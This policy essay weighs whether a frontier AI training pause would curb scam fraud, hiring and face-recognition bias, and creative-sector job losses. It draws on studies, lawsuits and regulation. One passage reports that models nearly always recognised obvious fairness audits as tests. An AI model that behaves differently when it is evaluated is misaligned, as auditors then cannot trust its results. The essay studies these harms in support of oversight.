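AI companies' reports add evidence from real accounts. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, not all of which ran scams. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. OpenAI benefits if that comparison looks favourable, and its data cover only its own service and the abuse it recognises there.

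### Whether better agents would speed it up

The strongest reason to expect a pause to slow fraud is that it could delay AI agents reliable enough to replace scam workers. Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87 per cent of them only made contact with victims and built trust, all by text. Reliable agents could replace most of that workforce and talk to far more victims at once, and police would have no compound to raid. The researchers expect full automation eventually. Scammers are already running small trials in which one worker handles several AI-written conversations at once.

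Phone scams could also be automated. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) presents a system that makes scam calls without human help and tests it on people playing employees who hold confidential company information. Bhatti and colleagues report that the system obtained such information at substantial rates.

Better models might also write better bait. Czybik and colleagues expect this, and the gap between their AI's 10 per cent and the human writers' 24 per cent suggests room for improvement.

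A pause would prevent less of this than it might seem, because the models in these trials were already well behind the frontier when the researchers published, and anyone can now download much stronger ones. A scammer who wanted to match human writers could start with those during a pause.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that only the syndicates' most skilled people handle the final stage, the request for money, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. The syndicates might give this stage to a much more capable AI agent, and a pause could delay that agent. I think this is the only real way a pause could slow fraud, but it is hard to say how much money it would save, since the syndicates already do this stage with few people. Break-ins to bank or company software depend more on frontier AI skill and are a separate problem.

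### Banks, phone calls and platforms

Every scam in the table has to end with a payment, so a bank can stop one without knowing whether AI was involved. One of the volunteers who clicked on Heiding and Lermen's emails, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money to a real scam before the bank declined the payment.

Britain has gone furthest in making banks reimburse scam victims. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to find and close the accounts that scammers use to collect money. Banks can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. They can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before.

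In the rule's first months, victims got back between 85 and 90 per cent of the money lost in cases it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. It is less clear whether the rule reduces fraud. Losses were already falling before it began, and they rose in early 2025, after it took effect. The rule also doesn't cover payments abroad or transfers to a victim's own cryptocurrency account, which scammers can then empty. That is a serious gap, since cryptocurrency featured in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. In the United States, federal law generally protects people against payments they didn't authorise, but not against those a scammer persuaded them to make.

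The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties from people who pose as a business or a government body. It doesn't cover someone who poses as a victim's grandchild, though the FTC proposed in 2024 to extend it to individuals. The larger problem is that fraud syndicates abroad, such as those in Myanmar, won't pay US fines.

Platforms are easier to reach. In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update the rule, or take other action, to address advertising software that may help impersonation scams. This software learns who responds to an advertisement and shows it to more people like them, so it can find targets for scammers. Platforms also earn money from these advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements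 for scams and banned goods, a figure Meta called rough and too inclusive. Requiring platforms to verify advertisers or share victims' losses would give them a reason to give up some of that money.

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission decided that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's consent to use one. Criminals will ignore the rule, but phone companies can't ignore it as easily. The company that carried the fake Biden calls paid $1 million. The rule does little to stop a person from making a single call with voice-changing software.

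Voice-cloning companies could require proof that the speaker consents, for example by having them read out a random sentence. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard of this kind. Some only asked customers to tick a box. A law requiring companies to check for consent would stop casual misuse of hosted services, but not the use of open voice models such as the copies of VibeVoice.

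Changing how people confirm requests would work against fraud that uses any model. A company can require staff to call back on a number they already have before changing a supplier's bank details, and a family can agree on a code word. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get into an account. Filters are less reliable. The university's commercial spam filter caught only one of 3,949 emails in their study. In the 2024 phishing trial, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 genuine ones. Eighteen is too few to tell how often it would block real mail, but a bank or email company could test that on a larger sample without waiting for a new model.

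### Fraud under a pause

Most fraud would continue unaffected by a pause. Phishing, cloned voices and business email scams use models that are already public or cheap to rent, and the crime groups, payment routes and advertising systems behind them don't depend on training runs. Fraud would probably grow considerably, since reported losses in the United States have been rising by a fifth or more a year.

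A pause might slow the growth of long scams that AI runs from first message to final payment, if today's agents turn out not to be good enough for the last stage. I think this effect would be small for the first few years, because scammers have yet to make full use of existing models. It would be somewhat larger under Plan A's opening stop than under a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP, which would still allow better small models for writing emails and copying voices.

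A pause would not reduce fraud. Fraud could get slightly worse if chips freed from training made inference cheaper, because the insiders' main complaint about AI was that it cost more than forced labour.

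## Bias in automated decisions

Tax offices, police forces and employers used software to score and match people long before ChatGPT, and much of the best-documented bias comes from those systems. Typically, the software turns a person's record into a score or recommendation, and an official or manager acts on it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes these systems as relatively simple tools for narrow predictions that often reflect the bias in their historical data. They take very little computation to train, so they fall far below every compute threshold in the pause proposals. More recently, employers have begun to screen applicants with large language models, which a pause could affect, at least in principle.

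### Childcare benefits, a mistaken arrest and a hiring lawsuit

Between roughly 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly pursued at least 26,000 parents for childcare benefit fraud, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who reviewed high-scoring claims got no explanation of the scores.

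The Dutch tax office's model only selected families to check. The heavy debts came from the office's interpretation of the law, under which parents could lose their whole allowance if they couldn't document a small part of the costs. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data. The state has offered each wronged parent at least €30,000.

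Police near Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. A face-recognition search had matched a blurry image of a shoplifter to his old driving licence photo. Police then put his picture in a photo line-up for a security contractor who had seen the shoplifter only on video. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. Most of the people arrested were Black.

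In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, though a few showed little difference. Better software would therefore help, but it doesn't take a frontier model. A standard open face-recognition network uses about 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP to process one photo and roughly three times as much to learn from it. Training on 17 million photos, 20 times each, comes to:

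17 × 10^6 × 20 × 7 × 10^10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/400 of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft requires approval. Only Plan A's opening stop would cover such a run, and it would also hold back the more accurate replacements.

The main American case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies using it rejected him more than 100 times. Some of the plaintiffs' rejections came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but the case continues on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group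 more than others.

In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to deny that request and break up the age group. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same silence or rejection from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. Nobody has yet proved in court that the software discriminated, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

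Better evidence comes from another vendor, pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking. For each job, pymetrics trained a small classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees, chosen by the employer, from those of random players.

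Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators may investigate if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most-selected group's and chance can't explain the gap. Over all applications, pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with games, recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But legally the test applies to each job separately. Of 772 positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. They failed even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model and the games didn't ask about race.

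### Changing only the name on an application

Researchers test language models the way economists have long tested employers, by sending in applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a race or gender. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates each and asked whether to call each one back. Four of the models show the range of results:

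| Model | Released | Gap by race (percentage points) | Gap by gender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | None detectable | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | None detectable | None detectable |

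GPT-3.5 was about as biased as the American employers in the largest field experiment, where distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. None of the thirteen models released from 2024 on significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Either bias is a problem for an employer who wants equal treatment. The study had only one model from 2023, so it is better evidence of how current models behave than of when or why the change happened.

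*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons found a reliable difference based on a person's name. In rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as any effect of race. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and could have missed small gaps in lending and triage rankings. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit as a fairness test, which makes good results on such audits less reassuring.

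Bias can also appear in salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each version. Male versions got higher average estimates than female ones in every combination of model and recruiter role, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A model could therefore be more likely to call a woman for interview and still suggest paying her less.

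In a 2025 experiment cited by Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates were then up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates.

### Dialect and age in newer models

The case that newer models are less biased rests mainly on tests with names, the easiest signal for a developer to test, and the results for dialect are much worse. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested how 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged short texts. When names signaled race, all 19 rated Black candidates slightly more hireable than white ones. When the same self-introductions appeared in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, all 19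 rated the dialect speakers less hireable, by 31 percentage points on average, and judged their content far less professional.

An earlier study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found this split in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the study as showing that the models described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but still judged people harshly when only dialect hinted at it. Training with human feedback had apparently suppressed negative statements about race without removing the association. The pattern extends beyond hiring and the United States. *From a River in Gilead* (2026) found that ten models linked both African American English and a Nigerian vernacular to more negative words about housing.

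Törnberg's dialect test used only 15 pairs of introductions, and few people write a formal résumé in dialect. The bias matters more for chat interviews, transcripts of recorded answers and messages to a landlord. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) cautions that researchers have yet to measure the bias's effect on final decisions. Even so, the bias was still present in GPT-5, which came out more than two years after GPT-4, so waiting for the next model doesn't look like a reliable fix.

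Post-training can also add a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open-weight models before and after post-training by asking each to choose between two job candidates. After post-training, the models were better at matching skills to jobs but 3.6 per cent less likely than before to call back older applicants. In one family of models, the age bias appeared during training on example answers.

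Even the MIRI draft would probably let developers correct that bias with more training on examples. Gender bias may be harder to remove. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that instruction tuning only partly reduced it, and that models with more gender bias before tuning generally had more afterwards. Removing the rest might require pretraining the models again, which the draft would forbid for the largest ones.

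### The same flaw at many employers

An applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can try another company, but a flaw in a shared base model can affect that applicant at every employer whose software is built on it. Tse and colleagues warn that such failures are correlated. Applicants, and even employers, may not be able to tell from a product's name which base model it uses.

Bone and colleagues measured how often all ten of their models turned down the same applicant. The share rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after. Some of this rise is legitimate, since better models should agree more often about who is qualified. But the share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, with age accounting for most of the difference.

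The pymetrics data show something similar with real applicants. Its models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average. If ten such decisions were independent, about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times (0.418^10). Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten. The shared vendor can't account for the whole difference, because weaker applicants would do badly anywhere. But 42 of the models served more than one company, and anyone such a model rejected at one company was automatically rejected if they applied to another that used it.

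Switching models may not help much, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. If a frontier pause slowed the release of new base models, companies might depend on the few existing ones for longer.

### Targets, cutoffs and appeals

Whoever deploys a model decides what it should predict, what score is good enough and what happens to people who fall below it. These choices can make a decision unfair even if the model is accurate.

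In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers estimated that fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A more powerful model would have predicted costs more accurately but kept the bias, because the hospitals needed to predict illness instead.

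The cutoff also matters. Suppose a model's scores have the same spread in two groups, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above the lower average, 50 per cent of the lower-scoring group pass, compared with 58 per cent of the other group. The ratio is 0.86, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer keeps the same model but raises the cutoff until only 5 per cent of the lower-scoring group pass, 7.4 per cent of the other group do, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

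An appeal can correct some of these errors, but only if the person learns of the decision and someone has the power to change it. Dutch officials reviewed the flagged claims by hand, but they did not know why the software had chosen them. Detroit's settlement may do more than a better algorithm would, because it requires police to find other evidence no matter how strong the match is.

### Discrimination law and the software vendor

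A harder question is whether American discrimination law covers the company that sold biased software as well as the employer that uses it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court in the Workday case decided Workday wasn't an employment agency but could plausibly be its customers' agent, because they may have delegated rejecting candidates to it. In March 2026 the judge held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination, though two federal appeals courts have ruled otherwise (HR Dive, 2026). In June the judge also let claims under California law proceed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that an agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination.

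These are early rulings, but they matter because a vendor can change its product for thousands of employers at once. Enforcement also relies more on private lawsuits now, since President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority. Such lawsuits are slow, and plaintiffs often can't get the data they need. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the case records contain no ages.

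Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies will also no longer have to carry out annual impact assessments. They will still have to disclose and keep records of automated decisions, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

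Colorado's amended AI law will let people who receive an unfavorable automated decision correct errors in their personal data and, in some cases, ask for human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes the law for exempting many industries and not letting individuals sue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it or Congress overrides it.

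The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, so providers will have to use high-quality data, manage risks and arrange for human oversight. However, the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The stated reason is that companies need technical standards first. The amendment that postponed the duties, in force since July 2026, also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should help with the problem in the Workday case, where testing for age bias requires knowing people's ages.

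New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit each year for software that largely decides who gets hired or promoted. Employers must publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish, because employers judge for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions for the law to apply.

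In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

The audit rule also has gaps that better enforcement wouldn't close. It covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it would miss the bias that Bone and colleagues found and much of what the Workday plaintiffs allege. An audit can pool data from several employers, and the pymetrics figures show how an overall average can hide failures in particular jobs. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using software that does badly in an audit. A stronger rule would test each job separately, include age, and require a change or a stated justification when a group falls below four-fifths.

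### Bias under the four-way test

A frontier training pause would not stop bias from welfare scoring, face recognition and traditional hiring software. Developers could still build both better and worse systems of these kinds. Whether the harm rises or falls would depend on courts, regulators and the organisations that use the systems.

Bias in language models used for screening would probably continue too, and it could affect more people as more employers adopt the software. Name bias against Black and female applicants is already small or absent in many callback tests of current models, so an employer still using an older model such as GPT-3.5 could switch to a current one during a pause. Dialect bias has persisted through several generations of models, so there is little reason to think a pause would delay a fix. A strict pause could make things slightly worse if it blocked a fix for some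 other bias.

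## Lost work and unpaid use in the creative trades

Illustrators, writers, translators, musicians and actors have two complaints about AI. Clients now generate text, pictures, voices and music that they used to pay people to make, and AI companies trained the models on creators' work without asking or paying. Either harm can happen without the other. Adobe says it trained its Firefly image generator on licensed stock pictures and out-of-copyright works, but a company that makes an advertisement with it may not hire an illustrator. A novelist whose books are in a training set may sell as many copies as before.

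### Freelance marketplaces after 2022

The clearest early evidence of lost work comes from online freelance marketplaces, where clients buy small jobs one at a time and can stop immediately. Ordinary employment changes more slowly. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that a salaried job bundles many tasks, so a company may use AI for some of them without changing the employment figures.

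Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered writing, editing and proofreading with people in occupations that ChatGPT affected less, before and after its release in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of changes that were common to both groups. If writers' jobs had fallen by 8 per cent and the other group's by 6, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be about 2 per cent.

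Writers on Upwork got an estimated 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 per cent less. Designers and artists got an estimated 2.1 per cent fewer jobs and also earned 5.2 per cent less after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. The average freelancer in the sample earned only about $200 a month on Upwork, so the loss came to roughly $10 a month, but many of these people rarely find work there. A good record did not protect freelancers, and if anything the most successful ones lost more.

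*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) examines clients' job posts on a large freelance platform. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that needs more manual effort. Posts for image work fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. The Decoder reports that writing posts fell most, by about 30 per cent, and that the study covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023.

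A 21 per cent fall in posts and a 2 per cent fall in jobs per freelancer can both be right. Hui and colleagues could only see profiles that were still active in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had given up and closed their account. Many posts also never lead to a job. The comparison groups could also bias both studies. If displaced writers start bidding for data entry work, data entry workers may lose jobs too, which would make the writers' losses look smaller by comparison.

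More recent research suggests that the effect has kept growing. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analysed 2.26 million Upwork contracts signed between January 2021 and March 2026. They modelled how many contracts a worker gets based on skills, credentials, reviews and hourly rate, and measured how much each factor contributes to the prediction. After ChatGPT's release, skills, credentials and reviews together counted for about 7.8 per cent less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in unexposed ones, and price counted for about 1.1 per cent more. Demand also moved towards cheaper workers. These effects were largest at the end of the period, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. The data cover all kinds of freelance work, not only the creative trades.

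*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, found that most of them used generative AI and that most of the users expected it to shrink their market. The interviews suggest that when clients use the same tools as workers, they base the price on the shorter working time. If a writer used to charge $200 for an article that took eight hours, and the client knows that AI has cut the job to three, the writer may get $75 and will need more than two and a half times as many commissions to earn the same. This can happen without the release of a new model, once clients learn how long the work now takes.

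### The models that took the work

The falls in 2022 and 2023 followed the release of models that are far behind today's. Hui and colleagues describe ChatGPT as having 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is below even the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24. The improved version in the first ChatGPT probably took a few times 10^24. Better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, so four years of gains would reduce 3 × 10^24 to under 4 × 10^22. A developer could do a training run of that size with approval under the MIRI draft, and without it under most other proposals. Nobody would need to, since much better models are free to download.

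A client who stopped hiring a copywriter in 2023 because GPT-3.5 was good enough has no reason to rehire the copywriter when a laboratory postpones its next model. A pause could therefore only affect future losses that depend on a better model than people already have.

Machine translation is an older example. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American areas with higher and lower use of Google Translate, and estimated that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translators' jobs by 2023 without it. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, and Google Translate was never a frontier system in the sense that pause campaigners mean.

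### Other causes, and studies that found little or no loss

The inference assumes that AI caused the losses, but other changes in the same period may have contributed. Freelance platforms boomed in the pandemic and then cooled. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many companies cut their marketing budgets. Comparing writers with data entry clerks accounts for these changes only if they affected both groups equally, which they may not have.

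AI's effect on staff jobs is even harder to determine. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Declines this deep and long had previously come only with the recessions of 2001 and 2008. But Politano says it is extremely difficult to prove how many of these losses AI caused, partly because media companies hide their use of AI to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights. Other possible causes include Hollywood's two long strikes in 2023 and spending cuts by streaming companies.

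Fifty thousand a year is about the average for the whole period, so the losses haven't sped up much even though AI models have improved greatly. That is some evidence against the idea that each better model destroys more jobs, though a total for all creative industries could hide large shifts between them.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. It covered 11 occupations that seemed exposed to chatbots, including journalism and marketing, found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than a per cent or two. The study ended in 2024, and Danish employees have more job security than freelancers on Upwork, so its results don't contradict the marketplace studies. But they are a good reason not to apply those studies' percentages to everyone who writes for a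 living.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand rose for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning, but fell for novices in those fields and for writing and translation, especially short jobs. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, likewise argues that freelancers with complex expertise can use AI to increase their value. The gains for skilled people are best documented in programming, so they are limited evidence that skilled illustrators will benefit.

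*Dream machine* (2026) reports a survey by the British royalty collector PRS for Music in which four in five music creators worried about competition from AI-generated music. Those who used AI in their own work reported higher earnings than those who didn't. The tools may have raised their incomes, or successful musicians may have had more time and money to try them.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs across the whole economy that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) puts call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its peak in December 2023. Neither figure would include a freelance illustrator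 who gets fewer commissions.

### What creators say has happened to them

Surveys cover people these statistics miss. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) reports the latest survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body. In 2026, 46 per cent of the illustrators who responded said they had lost work because a client used generative AI, up from about a third a year earlier.

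The Society of Authors, a British writers' union, found in early 2024 that 26 per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators who responded had lost work to AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports a survey of 258 published novelists in Britain. Thirty-nine per cent said AI had already reduced their income, often because they had lost the copywriting or translation work that supported their fiction. Fifty-nine per cent knew that someone had used their work to train a model without permission.

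Surveys have asked performers more about what they would refuse to do than about lost work. In December 2025 the British actors' union Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to let a production scan their bodies or faces without AI protections, and 99 per cent of those who voted said they would. The vote is a measure of their bargaining position and provides little evidence of how many parts they have lost.

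The surveys rely on self-reports, and people who have lost work to AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. A freelancer who stops hearing from a client usually has to guess why. Some of the 46 per cent would have had a bad year anyway, and without a comparison group the surveys can't show how many. But an illustrator whose client sends a generated picture and asks for corrections at half the fee knows what has happened, and a count of job posts would miss it. The surveys are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occur but weak evidence of their size. The rise from a third to nearly half is more informative than either figure alone, as long as similar people answered both times.

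### Hiring on the expectation of better models

Employers may also be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to be able to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025 for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance*. Sixty per cent said their organisations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent said they had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Some executives may have cited AI because it was a more flattering explanation than falling sales.

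If expectations matter this much, a pause could help even with harms that present models seem to cause. A games studio that expects image generators to replace junior artists in two years has little reason to train new artists now. It might hire some if it believed the tools would stay roughly as they are for ten years.

A pause would change a studio's hiring plans only if the studio expected it to slow the improvement of AI tools. A six-month pause would be too short to change hiring plans, and under most of the proposals a studio would still expect better image generators, because image, voice and music models are small or count as narrow and would be free to improve. Expectations also matter more for salaried jobs than for freelance ones, since a client who needs a logo this week will choose between an illustrator and the tools already available. A pause would therefore probably affect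 hiring, but mainly for staff writing and office work done with large language models, and only if the pause was long and employers expected it to last.

### Copying that a pause comes too late for

Developers copy works when they collect training data. A pause that forbade new training runs above a threshold would remove one reason to collect more, but it would not address the copying done for models already trained.

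Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online libraries in 2021 and 2022, according to court findings. The open letter calling for a pause came out in March 2023, so even an immediate and universal pause would have come too late to prevent this. Authors sued in 2024, and Anthropic agreed the next year to settle for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, rejecting arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

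ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books used to train* (2026) reports that the settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 per cent of them. The number of books covered is only about 7 per cent of the number of copies downloaded. Many copies were duplicates, and others did not qualify, for instance because nobody had registered the copyright in time. Authors often share the payment with their publishers, and legal fees come out of the total.

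The settlement paid for piracy, not for training. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models it had trained. William Alsup, the judge at the time, had ruled in June 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but that building a library from pirate sites was not. He also allowed Anthropic's purchase and scanning of printed books. A company that does the same owes the author nothing beyond the price of one copy.

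### What the courts have decided about training

In the United States, most of these copyright cases depend on fair use, a rule that allows copying protected works without permission for some purposes. Judges weigh four factors, and the two that matter most here are whether the new use has a different purpose from the original and whether it harms the original's market. The number of copyright suits against AI companies rose from about 30 at the end of 2024 to more than 70 a year later, according to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*.

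| Case | Court and date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | California, June 2025 | Training was fair use, pirated library was not; settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | California, June 2025 | Meta won on fair use because the authors lacked evidence of market harm |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | London, November 2025 | Getty lost most of its claims; it may appeal on some points |
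| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Munich, November 2025 | Song lyrics stored in a model are copies; appeal pending |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | US appeals court, September 2026 | Training a rival search tool was not fair use |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | New York | Awaiting a fair use ruling |

The Meta ruling was narrower than it looked. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the judge thought that training is usually not fair use, but that Meta won because lawyers for the authors who sued it argued the case poorly. Traverse Legal's *AI Copyright Litigation* says that the ruling left room for plaintiffs with better evidence of "market dilution", the argument that a flood of generated books lowers demand for human ones. This argument connects the two harms, because a court that accepted it would treat lost work as a reason to rule unpaid copying illegal.

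The appeals decision in the Thomson Reuters case is the first of its kind in the United States. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal rulings to train a competing search engine, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the reasoning threatens companies like OpenAI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use, so writers don't all take the same side. The judges stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

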